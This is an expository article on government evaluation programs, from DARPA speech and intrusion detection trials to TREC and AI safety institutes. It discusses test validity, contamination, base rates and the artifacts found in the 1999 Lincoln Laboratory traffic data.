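# Government evaluation programs from DARPA's intrusion detection trials to AI safety institutes

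## Government evaluation programs and what it means for a test to stay valid

A government evaluation program is a series of tests of computer systems that a public body runs or pays for under common rules. Such programs have tested speech recognizers, search engines, software that watches networks for intruders and, most recently, general-purpose AI models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organized most of the early ones. DARPA funds research for the US military. NIST, called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, is a measurement laboratory in the US Commerce Department.

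The main programs, by the year they started:

- 1987: DARPA held the first of its benchmark tests of continuous speech recognition, the transcription of whole spoken sentences.
- 1992: NIST and the Department of Defense began the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly test of search systems that, according to NIST's *About TREC*, started as part of a larger text-processing program named TIPSTER.
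- 1996: NIST ran its first speaker recognition evaluation, a test of whether software can tell who is talking, with 10 systems and 4,000 trials, as Greenberg (2024) recounts in *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*.
- 1998 and 1999: DARPA paid for two rounds of tests of intrusion detection systems, on simulated network traffic from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.
- 2023: Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced AI models, and the United States announced one of its own at NIST.

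### The common task method

DARPA began formally testing speech systems to answer a charge of bad faith. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, had chaired the National Academy of Sciences committee whose 1966 report led the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he published a letter that did even more damage to speech recognition. He complained that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything from it. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". According to *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman's 2010 obituary of the IBM speech researcher, most American companies and universities then left the field or kept to very limited problems.

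Jelinek's group at IBM had meanwhile found a way to run experiments by fixing the recordings and the measure in advance, then comparing algorithms by their scores. Charles Wayne, who started a new speech program at DARPA in 1986, extended the comparison from algorithms to research groups. In this approach, called the common task method, many groups work on one defined task with shared data, and a neutral body scores them with one measure.

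Liberman thinks DARPA's main motive at first was to persuade skeptics that the new program would avoid what Pierce had called glamour and deceit. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim more mildly, as additional rigor. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports that skeptical funders objected that no amount of measuring turns water into gasoline. Some researchers also objected, feeling they were back in first grade.

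Pallett (1988) described the first rounds for the Bureau of Standards in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*. Those rounds left much room for argument about the results. In March 1987 the research company BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, for a recognizer adapted to each speaker. About a month later Carnegie Mellon University reported results on a different 100 sentences from ten speakers, for a recognizer meant to work with anyone. Nobody could rank the two systems on that evidence. The laboratories also spelled their output differently. Carnegie Mellon's system could print "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", while BBN's printed "San Diego" as two words where the official word list had one. With such differences, a developer could always blame a bad score on the scoring. So the Bureau wrote a common scoring program, using features from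 the laboratories' own programs, and required one standard spelling for every word. By June 1988 it had a single set of 300 sentences from 12 speakers for both kinds of recognizer.

DARPA also sent people to speak to the machines in person. Error rates for these live talkers were about the same as for the recorded speakers, but higher than for some of the practiced speakers that certain laboratories used in demonstrations. A sponsor who has seen only demonstrations may therefore expect too few errors.

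The method outlasted its original purpose. It gave newcomers a defined task and the data to attempt it. Liberman credits it above all with demonstrating gradual progress, which justified steady funding for decades before any product succeeded. Church and Hestness report that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour.

### Training data, test data and the two kinds of error

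Training data are the examples developers use to build a system. Test data are the examples used to score it, which the developers set aside or someone else withholds from them. The separation matters because a system that had only memorized its training examples would get them all right and still fail on anything new.

Each test item (a recording, say, or a stretch of network traffic) comes with a reference answer, the label against which the evaluator scores the system's output. The score is then an average over items:

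R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ is a test item, yᵢ its reference answer, ℓ the penalty for a mismatch between output and answer, and n the number of items. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes this empirical error from the expected error, the average penalty over all the items that the same source could produce. People want to know the expected error, but the evaluator can compute only the empirical error.

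Many government tests ask a system to detect whether something is present, such as an attack or a particular voice. A detector can fail by not flagging a real case (a miss) or by flagging something that is not one (a false alarm). Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold, so operators can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold.

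Suppose a detector examines 10,000 network sessions, of which 100 are attacks. At a strict threshold it flags 60 attacks and 50 harmless sessions, which gives a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of about 0.5%. If the operator lowers the threshold, the detector might flag 90 attacks and 990 harmless sessions, which makes both rates 10%. The software has not improved, and someone now has to read 1,080 alarms to find 90 attacks. A claim that one product "catches more attacks" than another is therefore meaningless without the false alarm rates. Church and Hestness set a stricter standard, that a new method should do better than the old one at every threshold. A single summary number makes systems easy to rank, but it can hide the fact that one misses fewer attacks while another raises fewer false alarms.

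### Validity belongs to a conclusion

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score, for a stated use. This is close to the definition in the American professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Shepard (2016) presents as a consensus after a century of disagreement. Under this definition, validity is a property of conclusions, not datasets, and the same score may support one conclusion well and another hardly at all.

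Some theorists treat validity as a property of the instrument, so that a thermometer is valid because temperature causes its reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard this causal account of what a measurement is as complementary to the account of what people may infer from it. The second account is more useful for government tests because researchers, program managers and ministers want different things from the same table of scores.

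Suppose intrusion detectors A and B run on the same recorded traffic, which contains 100 attacks, with both thresholds set for false alarms on 1% of harmless sessions. A misses 20 attacks and B misses 35. One conclusion is that A is better than B on traffic of this kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for such an inference: the test data are independent of the systems, the items are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. The last condition is easy to check roughly. With 100 attacks, a gap of 15 percentage points is about 2.4 times its standard error (treating the two sets of results as independent), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 attacks, the same gap would be about one standard error, which is too small to justify ranking the detectors.

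A buyer might also conclude from the same score that A is safe to deploy. Meeting those three conditions would not justify this conclusion, because A can beat B every time while both are too weak to rely on. The buyer would have to show that A does as well on other networks, and against attackers who know A is there and choose their methods accordingly. The buyer would also need to know how much harm a missed attack would do, which the score does not measure. Missing one attack in five might be tolerable for a company with other defenses but ruinous for a power station.

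There was a similar split between rankings and levels in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that was for years the main test of image recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that in 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test with new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did 11% to 14% worse on the new set, but their order stayed the same. The original results were still a reliable guide to which models were better, but the published error rates did not hold for fresh photographs, even though the new set differed from the old only in small ways. TREC shows a similar pattern. Soboroff and Awad (2026) report in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* that people disagree about which documents are relevant to a search, but comparisons between search methods hold steady when the judgments change.

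The people who run government programs have mostly been careful about this boundary. NIST's *Speaker Recognition* lists the aims of that series as advancing the technology, measuring the state of the art and finding promising approaches, but not approving products. NIST's *Call for Participation* (2026) for TREC forbids advertising claims based on the results. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute's tests would not aim to designate any system "safe" and that the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the same institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), gives a reason, which is that the science is too young for tests to work as certification. But AI safety institutes face a different kind of pressure than DARPA did. DARPA's program managers mostly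 needed to know which approach to fund, and a ranking was enough for that, whereas a government that tests an AI model for dangerous abilities wants to know the level of those abilities.

Low scores can mislead as well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which social scientists ran in 2017, participants submitted 160 models that used survey data on more than 4,200 families to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out. The best result Freiesleben and Zezulka cite for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Concluding from this that life outcomes are unpredictable would require further evidence that the models were varied enough, the sample was large enough and the survey contained the relevant facts. Similarly, an AI model that fails a test of an ability may still have it, and the AI Security Institute concedes that its methods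 fall far short of eliciting everything a determined user could get out of a system.

### Four ways to lose validity

A test may be unrepresentative from the start. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes two ways this can happen, drawn from the psychologist Samuel Messick: the test leaves out part of the ability in question, or the scores depend on something other than that ability. An example of the second is an artifact, an accidental regularity in test data that lets a system score well without doing the intended task. The early speech tests had a mild defect of this second kind. For the March 1987 test, the Bureau generally used the first 25 sentences on each speaker's tape. Pallett noted with regret that people read carefully at the start of a recording session and more casually toward the end, and the sentences for June 1988 may have come from later in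 the sessions. Some of the difference in scores between the two rounds could therefore reflect how attentively a dozen people were reading.

The problem is much larger when a test measures something abstract. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarizes a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition, and nearly half came without any argument or evidence that they measured it. The problem is bad for safety benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites 2024 research in which model rankings on many of them closely followed a score for general capability. If that is right, a developer can raise a model's safety ranking by making it more capable without making it safer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) proposes checking whether a test covers the whole ability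 or only the part that is easy to measure, and whether scores predict performance in actual use. Speech research often did poorly on the second check. Church and Hestness call this problem "Godfrey's gap", after Jack Godfrey, who observed a large difference between systems' results in academic contests and their results on the tasks that sponsors cared about. Fresh test items do not help here, because items drawn in the same way have the same defect.

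Test items, or near copies of them, can also end up in a system's training data. This contamination breaks the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, that the test data be independent of the system. Before the June 1988 test, DARPA's researchers noticed that 8 of the 12 test speakers also appeared in recordings that laboratories might use for training. A recognizer that has already learned a voice has an advantage with it, even on new sentences, so the researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. Contamination helps only the systems that saw the items, so it can overturn even the modest conclusion that A beats B. Models trained on web text can absorb a published test without anyone intending it. Using new items that nobody outside the evaluating body has seen does fix this problem.

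A developer can tune a system to a test without any leak, by repeatedly trying changes and keeping those that raise the score. After enough rounds, the system fits the peculiarities of those test items. Suppose a developer has 100 variants of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 items. Chance alone spreads the scores with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If the variants err independently, the best will score about 83%, and the developer will report a false gain of about three points. With 10,000 items, the false gain shrinks to about one point.

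It is less clear how much harm tuning does in practice. Researchers had tuned their systems on ImageNet for years, yet when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test, they found that the newest models lost less accuracy than the older ones. Tuning would probably have hurt the newest models most, so they blamed the drop on slight differences in the new photographs. Machine translation developers began to optimize their systems automatically against BLEU, a formula that scores a translation by its overlap with human ones. Church and Hestness report that this worked remarkably well, although they would have expected it to produce bad translations with good scores. Both results are encouraging, but they come from large public tests and developers who mostly wanted better systems. They are weak evidence about a small test, or about a developer with a strong reason to pass.

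Finally, a test can lose validity because the world changes and the test does not. Church and Hestness call language a moving target, and a system trained on old news will have to handle new stories. Attackers change their methods too. Systems may also become too good for a test. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that was once a serious test of machine learning, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, which leaves almost no room to tell better methods from worse ones. An evaluator's shortcuts can also fail, as TREC's practice of judging only part of each document collection did once the collections grew very large. If system A beat system B on 1998 traffic, that result still stands, but we can no longer infer from it that A would beat B on today's traffic.

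### Validity and longevity

A test can remain in use for decades after its scores have stopped supporting the conclusions people draw from them. Researchers choose a dataset because it is free and familiar and because earlier papers report results on it, and those reasons still apply after someone finds a flaw. Data derived from DARPA's 1998 intrusion detection trial continued to circulate long after its defects were publicly known. In search research, Soboroff, in *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, describes a series of small datasets that began in the 1960s with the Cranfield collection, which had 1,400 abstracts from aerospace journals and 200 queries. Each dataset had its own quirks and bugs, and none held more than about 10,000 documents. Researchers made do with them into the 1980s because collecting and labeling anything much larger was too expensive.

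In 1991 DARPA asked NIST for a dataset of about a million documents. NIST instead proposed a series of open workshops in which participants would help build the data, look for faults in it and apply what they learned to the next year's set. The workshops became TREC, whose tests have kept changing. Its 34th edition, in 2025, had 73 groups and ten separate tasks, and NIST announced seven tasks for 2026, three of them new. NIST's speaker recognition evaluation has changed in a similar way, and in 2024 it had separate tracks for audio, video and the two combined, according to *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026). Both programs kept an organization that could replace the test items and a sponsor willing to pay for that.

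Even this sort of longevity is weak evidence of validity, because a chart of falling error rates helps a program manager defend a budget whether or not the test resembles the sponsor's own task. Godfrey's gap persisted for years while the charts looked excellent.

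## Realism of test data in the DARPA intrusion detection evaluations

In the late 1990s a developer could easily show that an intrusion detection system recognized a particular attack, but measuring how often it raised false alarms was much harder. That required ordinary traffic from a working network, and organizations do not release recordings of their staff's e-mail and passwords. DARPA was funding several such systems and wanted to compare them, so in 1998 it paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to produce traffic that everyone could share.

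### Why the laboratory simulated its traffic

*Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems without Attacking your Friends*, by Cunningham, Lippmann and colleagues, describes three ways of getting the data that the evaluators considered. One was to record traffic at an Air Force base and occasionally attack a few of its machines. No base commander would want that, and the recordings would expose private messages and weaknesses in the network. The traffic might also already include attacks by real intruders, which the evaluators would label as normal. They would then count a false alarm against any system that detected one.

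Another way to produce test data was to replace the passwords, addresses and message text in recordings of real traffic, then insert attacks. There was so much traffic that software would have to make the replacements, with people only spot-checking the results, so some private material would probably get through. The evaluators also feared that inserting attacks into a recording would create artifacts.

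The evaluators simulated both normal traffic and attacks on a private network. Their stated reasons were to protect sensitive information, to be sure which sessions were attacks, and to prevent artifacts. The simulation did well on the first two counts but failed on the third, although the extent of the failure became clear only in 2003.

### The test bed and the 1998 round

The laboratory first recorded which network services people used at one Air Force base, and how heavily. It then built a small isolated network in which a router separated a fictional base named Eyrie from a simulated internet. A modified Linux operating system let a few computers send packets (the small units in which networks carry data) from thousands of addresses. Scripts simulated managers reading and answering mail, secretaries writing memos, and programmers writing and compiling code. People performed the tasks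 that were too complicated to script.

*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) lists ten ways the simulated traffic resembled the base's, including the number of connections per day, the share of each main service, the rise and fall of traffic over the day, and how often users mistyped their passwords. Web browsing sessions began at random times, at a rate that varied with the hour, and each covered between 1 and 50 pages. The scripts mostly controlled real programs such as browsers and mail readers, and the operating systems produced the packets. The packets were therefore genuine, but they came from a handful of machines, and none of the ten similarities concerned the packets' technical details.

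The 1998 attacks fell into four classes:

- Probes scan a network for machines and weaknesses.
- Denial-of-service attacks crash or overload a machine.
- Remote-to-local attacks give an outsider access to a machine on which he has no account.
- User-to-root attacks give an ordinary user the powers of an administrator.

The laboratory launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types at three Unix machines and a router. It gave the attackers different roles, including a spy who left a back door for later use and a novice who broke in and went away. Participants received seven weeks of training data with the attacks labeled, then two weeks of unlabeled test data. They ran their own systems at their own sites and sent back the results for scoring, so the evaluators did not have to learn to operate ten unfamiliar systems.

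Six research groups took part. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the best systems caught more than 60% of probes and user-to-root attacks with no more than 10 false alarms a day. In the other two attack classes, they caught about 80% of the attack types that had appeared in the training data and fewer than 25% of the new ones. The Air Force Research Laboratory tested some of the same systems live, on four hours of traffic, and got similar detection rates. This agreement only weakly supports the realism of the data, because the developers had tuned their systems on Lincoln Laboratory's training traffic for both tests.

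### The 1999 round

Because detection systems had been weak at catching new attacks, the laboratory designed the 1999 round around them. It added a Windows NT target, attacks from inside the base, and a fifth class of attack, called data attacks, in which someone removes files that are not allowed to leave the base. It also wrote down the base's rules for the first time, as a security policy.

The training data covered three weeks, and this time two of them contained no attacks. The clean weeks were for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Signature detectors look for patterns left by known attacks. The 1998 training data had contained attacks throughout, so an anomaly detector could have learned to classify some of them as normal.

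Eight sites entered 18 systems. The laboratory launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types during the training weeks and two test weeks. An alert counted as a detection if it identified the right victim during the attack or within a minute before or after it. Each system was scored only on the kinds of attack its developers said it was designed to detect. Nearly all the systems reached their best detection rate with fewer than 10 false alarms a day.

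The table gives the best system's detection rate for each class and target, at no more than 10 false alarms a day, with the number of attacks in brackets. Lippmann and colleagues did not list rates of 40% or lower.

| Attack class | Solaris | Windows NT | SunOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 63% (19) | 69% (16) | 88% (8) | 84% (19) |
| Probe | 60% (5) | 80% (5) | 60% (5) | 60% (8) |
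| Remote to local | 50% (12) | 40% or less (12) | 67% (3) | 64% (25) |
| User to root | 100% (11) | 40% or less (13) | 40% or less (3) | 40% or less (10) |
| Data | 100% (6) | 40% or less (5) | no attacks | 40% or less (4) |

Another 11 probes swept the whole network, and the best system caught 46% of them. Many of these groups are too small for a ranking to mean much, but the contrast in the user-to-root row is large. The Solaris machine kept a detailed audit log of what its programs did, and systems that read the log caught all of these attacks. SunOS and Linux had no comparable log, and developers had little experience with the one on Windows NT. A later analysis found that simple signatures could have detected all but two of the Windows attacks in the logs, with far fewer than 10 false alarms a day.

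The systems again failed mainly on new attacks. The best system in each class detected, on average, 72% of old attacks carried out openly and 19% of new ones. With 113 old attacks and 45 new ones, that gap is much too wide to be due to chance. For 21 of the 58 attack types, even the best system detected no more than half the attacks, and no system detected any attacks of ten types.

The laboratory had also rebuilt some old attacks to evade the network-based systems it had tested in 1998. In one, the attacker padded the attack script with extra characters so that no suspicious word appeared in it, sent it to the victim by ordinary file transfer, and removed the padding there with a text editor. While the script ran, another program filled the screen with junk text. The attacker then read a secret file, restored its original permissions and deleted the script. Systems that watched only the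 network mostly missed such attacks. Systems that read the Solaris log did well because it recorded what the machine had done. Stealthy probes got through because their packets came a minute or more apart, which kept them below the fixed thresholds in many detection rules.

### McHugh's critique: the background traffic

In November 2000 John McHugh, a security researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, a long critique of the program, mostly of its 1998 round. He called the evaluation work impressive in many ways and the only large-scale attempt at an objective test. He relied as far as possible on published documents, on the principle that other researchers should be able to repeat an experiment from the public record. The critique therefore identifies claims for which the laboratory had published no evidence, though unpublished evidence may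 have existed for some of them.

McHugh's most serious complaint was about the background traffic. False alarms come from harmless activity, so a false alarm rate measured on simulated traffic is informative only if the same system would behave similarly on real traffic. He found no sign that anyone had checked this, even in a pilot study. The published comparisons with the Air Force base covered the words in e-mail messages and the frequency of Unix commands. Real networks also carry a lot of garbage that looks just like attacks, such as oddly fragmented packets and sudden floods from faulty software, but as far as he could tell, the simulation included none.

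Harmless scans also seemed to be missing from the test data. They are so common on real networks that many operators set their systems to ignore short ones. In the test, a developer could flag every scan without raising false alarms.

Lippmann and colleagues gave a partial answer in 2000. They had chosen details such as word frequencies so that the simulated traffic would trigger about as many false alarms as the Air Force's own detector, ASIM, produced in operation. This is the right kind of check, but ASIM searches text for suspicious keywords, so the check supports conclusions about other keyword systems and almost none about detectors that study packet headers, the technical fields at the front of each packet. The evaluators conceded that their false alarm rates "may not represent operational false alarm rates at any location". They planned to test a few of the best systems on live traffic.

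McHugh also thought the simulated base had suspiciously little traffic. On four training days he calculated average rates of 9 to 51 kilobits a second, for a site that supposedly had hundreds of workstations. A single building at Portland State University, with about 100 workstations, averaged around 500. The evaluators replied that their traffic matched the base as they had measured it in 1998, and that small files were easier to download. A small base in 1998 may well have had that little traffic, but then the figure of fewer than 10 false alarms a day applies only to networks with similarly light traffic. McHugh estimated that at more usual traffic rates there could be ten to a hundred times as many.

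### The attack mix

The 1998 data contained 114 user-to-root attacks, 99 denial-of-service attacks, 64 probes and 34 remote-to-local attacks. Probes are far more common than other attacks on real networks. McHugh objected that nobody had justified the mix and that an overall detection rate based on it would be a poor measure of performance in the field.

The mix of attacks can change which system looks better. Suppose system A catches 90% of probes and 40% of all other attacks, while system B catches 50% of probes and 60% of the others. On the 1998 mix, A catches about 50% of attacks overall and B about 58%. On a network where nine attacks in ten are probes, A catches 85% and B 51%. The ImageNet ranking held up on new photographs, but an overall ranking of detectors may change with the mix if the systems have different strengths.

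The laboratory played down the overall rate when it discussed the results with researchers in August 1999. According to McHugh, however, DARPA clearly wanted a single number for comparing systems. Reporting the 1999 results by class and target was a good improvement, because readers can reweight the classes to suit a particular network. But it does not account for differences within a class, which were large. McHugh pointed out that the laboratory had classified attacks by the attacker's goal, so two denial-of-service attacks might have nothing in common that a detector could observe.

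The attacks were also spread unevenly across machines. In the 1998 test data, 45 attacks hit one Solaris machine, while the many simulated workstations received only scans. Anyone who noticed this pattern in the training data could have configured a system to watch only a few machines, which would have reduced false alarms without making the system any better. The rules seem to have allowed this, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing it.

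### What counts as one false alarm

A false alarm rate depends on the unit counted in its denominator. In 1998 the laboratory used the session, meaning one connection between two machines from start to finish. McHugh argued that the right unit is whatever body of data a system examines before it decides whether to raise an alarm, which may be a packet, a session or a series of sessions. If a day's traffic consists of a million packets in 10,000 sessions, and a detector raises 10 false alarms, its false alarm rate is 0.001% of packets but 0.1% of sessions. DARPA had set a goal of 0.1%, and McHugh wanted DARPA to specify the unit.

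The 1999 evaluation stopped scoring detectors by session because participants had found it hard to match their alerts to the laboratory's list of sessions, and some inside attacks produced no network traffic at all. Participants instead reported a time and a victim for each alert. This was simpler, but it left no total from which to calculate a false alarm percentage, and the laboratory gave false alarms only as a number per day. Replaying a recording at ten times the speed would raise that number tenfold, though the detector would make the same decisions.

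The same problem affected the laboratory's error curves. Such a curve normally plots the share of attacks detected against the share of harmless items flagged, as the threshold moves. NIST's speech evaluations use a variant, along with a fixed weight for each kind of error. Lincoln Laboratory's later curves instead had false alarms per day on the horizontal axis. McHugh traced this practice to 1970s research on word spotting, the detection of particular words in recorded speech. Stephen Moshier, who had founded a company in that field, recalled that a military customer thought a user could handle alarms up to a certain rate. Moshier called this "a model of the user, not a model of the incoming voice signals". McHugh accepted that an operator's workload is worth reporting, provided the evaluator states the traffic rate and also counts true alarms, since they take time too.

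Many of the systems could not produce a proper curve, because a program that looks for a fixed pattern either finds it or does not, which gives a single point. For 1999 the laboratory asked participants to attach a degree of confidence to each alert. One suggestion was that a system recognizing an attack in four steps should report 25% confidence after the first. McHugh thought this was clearly wrong, because matching a quarter of a pattern does not make an attack 25% likely. Turning a partial match into a probability requires knowing how often such matches are attacks on a real network, and nobody had those figures. Many participants kept reporting only confidence values of zero or one.

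### The base-rate problem

The denominator matters because attacks are rare compared with everything else on a network. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson worked out the consequences for a small site with a few dozen users. The site produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so only about 20 of the million records come from attacks.

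Write I for "this record comes from an intrusion" and A for "the detector raises an alarm". The operator wants to know P(I|A), the probability that an alarm is real. By Bayes' theorem,

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(¬I)·P(A|¬I)]

where P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|¬I) the false alarm rate. Suppose the detector catches 70% of the attack records, which gives 14 true alarms a day. With a false alarm rate of 0.001% there are also about 10 false alarms, so 14 alarms out of 24, or 58%, are real. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, DARPA's goal, there are 14 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only 1.4% are real. Better detection hardly helps. If the detector caught all 20 attack records at the higher false alarm rate, the share of real alarms would rise only to 2%.

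Axelsson believed that most operators would lose faith in a system if even half its alarms were false. This is the least certain part of the argument, because the evidence came from studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants, and nobody had tested the claim with security staff.

Another objection is that a system can discard most harmless records with little computation before making any difficult decisions, so a higher error rate on the remainder would be tolerable. McHugh partly agreed, and saw it as another reason to settle what unit to count. Grouping records has a similar effect. If the detector judges blocks of ten related records, there are 100,000 blocks a day, and two contain attacks. At the same error rates, it raises an average of 1.4 true alarms and 1 false alarm a day. The share of alarms that are real is still 58%, but the operator has a tenth of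 the work.

This problem was hard to see in the 1999 test because attacks were so common, with roughly 200 over ten test days, or about 20 a day. A system that caught half of them and raised 10 false alarms a day would have seemed quite trustworthy, since half its alarms would have been real. On a network with ten times the traffic and two attacks a day, the same system might raise 100 false alarms for each attack it caught.

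### Why the systems failed

McHugh also complained that scores alone did not help developers. A detection rate does not show whether a system missed an attack because its whole approach was wrong or because no one had yet written a rule for it. Some researchers credited the program with much of their progress, but others told McHugh that a third to a half of their effort had gone into evaluation work that gained them little or nothing.

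The laboratory fixed this in 1999, after McHugh and others had raised it at the August meeting. Participants now had to explain their misses and their most confident false alarms. Many of the misses had simple causes. Several systems did not monitor ARP, the protocol computers on a local network use to find one another, so they missed an attack that forged ARP messages. Developers had often left such gaps on purpose, because they had been told to work on methods rather than complete coverage. McHugh found these results encouraging, since a commercial version could fill the gaps. The false alarms worried him more. Developers attributed them to normal variation in traffic and to its overlap with attack traffic, which may be a limit of the methods themselves.

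Neither round tested a commercial product. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the research systems were much better than a simple keyword-spotting system, which they said used the same technology as many commercial products. McHugh called this baseline a straw man because the two existing systems the evaluators cited as typical were considerably more sophisticated. The 1998 results therefore do not show that DARPA's systems were better than what a buyer could already get.

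McHugh and the evaluators agreed on the most important finding, that the systems were poor at detecting new attacks. Lippmann and colleagues argued that this finding depended little on the test bed, because they could trace each miss to something the system did not examine or had no rule for. McHugh accepted this but thought it made the program's cost harder to justify, since a much cheaper study could have shown the same thing. He attributed some of the shortcomings to limited funding rather than poor judgment, writing that with more money the laboratory might have validated its data and run pilot studies.

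### Artifacts in the simulated packets

McHugh had asked whether the artificial traffic affected the results, and had answered only "Perhaps and perhaps not". Mahoney and Chan, at the Florida Institute of Technology, provided evidence that it could in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (2003). They had noticed that one of their own anomaly detectors was catching attacks by their time to live, a counter in every packet that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. In the 1999 data, this counter was often one lower in attack packets than in normal ones, probably because the laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when both had the same source address.

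To test how much such accidents could help a detector, Mahoney and Chan wrote one that "could not possibly work". It examines only one byte of each packet that opens a connection to the base. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur. Afterwards it raises an alarm for any new value, unless it has detected another anomaly within the past minute. They chose promising bytes using the first two weeks of data, trained the detector on the attack-free third week and tested it on the last two.

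The best version checked the third byte of the sender's address. It caught 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms in the whole test. The four best systems in the official evaluation had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed for, with up to 100 false alarms. The version that checked the time-to-live field caught 24 attacks with only 4 false alarms.

They then mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a server in their department. With the mixed traffic, the address version caught no attacks, and the time-to-live version caught 5 and raised 43 false alarms.

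A comparison of the laboratory's attack-free traffic with the university's explains why.

| Feature of incoming traffic | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Different sender addresses opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Different time-to-live values | 9 | 177 |
| Different TCP window sizes (a field in each header) | 7 | 523 |
| Different browsers and other web clients | 5 | 807 |
| Different versions of SSH, a remote login program | 1 | 32 |
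| TCP packets with checksum errors | none | about 0.02% |

The real sample was larger, which accounts for some of the difference in variety, but the two kinds of traffic also differed in when new addresses appeared. Half of the simulated addresses appeared in the first 0.1% of the traffic and new ones were rare after that, whereas 53% of the addresses in the real traffic appeared only in the second half. An anomaly detector trained on the simulation therefore learned a very narrow model of normal traffic. Harmless traffic rarely departed from that model, while attacks often did because they came from other machines, so this artifact of the simulation both reduced false alarms and increased detections.

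Mahoney and Chan also tested five more serious anomaly detectors, four of them their own. One, called LERAD, caught 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 after they mixed in real traffic. They judged 49 of the 87 detections (56%) and 25 of the 30 (83%) plausible, meaning that the detector had reacted to something the attack really involved. LERAD caught 26 attacks mainly by the sender's address in the simulated traffic and none that way in the mixed traffic.

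The results for the fifth detector, a public program called SPADE, suggest that adding traffic does not simply make any detector's job harder. When SPADE took the sender's address into account, mixing in the traffic reduced its detections from 6 to 1 or 2. In its default mode, which ignores that address, it caught 8 attacks before the mixing and between 7 and 9 after it. The numbers are small, but an artifact in the sender addresses would produce this pattern.

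The study is limited because all its real traffic came from one university server behind a firewall, several years after the simulation. Mahoney and Chan also called their rules for judging whether a detection was plausible somewhat subjective, and they could not test every feature. Their result does not overturn the official 1999 rankings, because most of the leading systems used signatures or the Solaris log, and odd packet headers would have helped them little. One exception may be ADAM, a data mining system that modeled addresses and port numbers and did well on denial-of-service attacks, but Mahoney and Chan did not retest it. The artifacts were a greater danger to researchers who later used the data to develop anomaly detectors, and by 2000 more than 90 sites had downloaded the 1998 set.

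### Looking realistic and being realistic where it counts

The laboratory reproduced features that a person watching the base's network would notice, such as busy mornings, plausible e-mail and secretaries who mistype their passwords, but a detector may use none of these. A test supports conclusions about a detector only if the features the detector uses vary in harmless traffic about as much as they do on a real network, and if the attacks differ from harmless traffic only in ways that real attacks do. Time-to-live values, which mean nothing to a human observer, were enough to produce two dozen detections.

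The same data can therefore be realistic enough for testing one system but useless for testing another. The simulated packets were probably adequate for testing whether a signature detector recognized a known attack, because the laboratory mostly ran real attack programs. One exception was smurf, an attack that floods a victim with replies from many other machines. The laboratory imitated it instead of running published attack code, and the resulting packets can be identified by their checksum errors. The data were bad for measuring how many false alarms an anomaly detector would raise.

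An evaluator can check for this without publishing private traffic. It can run the same detectors on simulated traffic and on a real network, keep the recordings private, and release only the two false alarm rates. McHugh asked for essentially this comparison, and the evaluators said they would do it next. An evaluator can also enter a deliberately crude detector, as Mahoney and Chan did, and if it scores well, look for an artifact in the data. Both checks take little work compared with producing nine weeks of simulated traffic, but they cover only the features that the chosen detectors use. The evaluator therefore has to repeat them when a new kind of system enters the test.

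Mahoney and Chan's own fix, mixing real traffic into the simulated data, requires a supply of real traffic. That traffic contains the same kinds of private messages and passwords that led the laboratory to simulate the base's traffic.

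## Released data after a program ends, and the case of KDD Cup 99

DARPA stopped scoring intrusion detectors in 1999, but researchers still use the 1998 traffic, mostly in a converted form that neither DARPA nor Lincoln Laboratory made. Nobody seems to have been responsible for maintaining that version.

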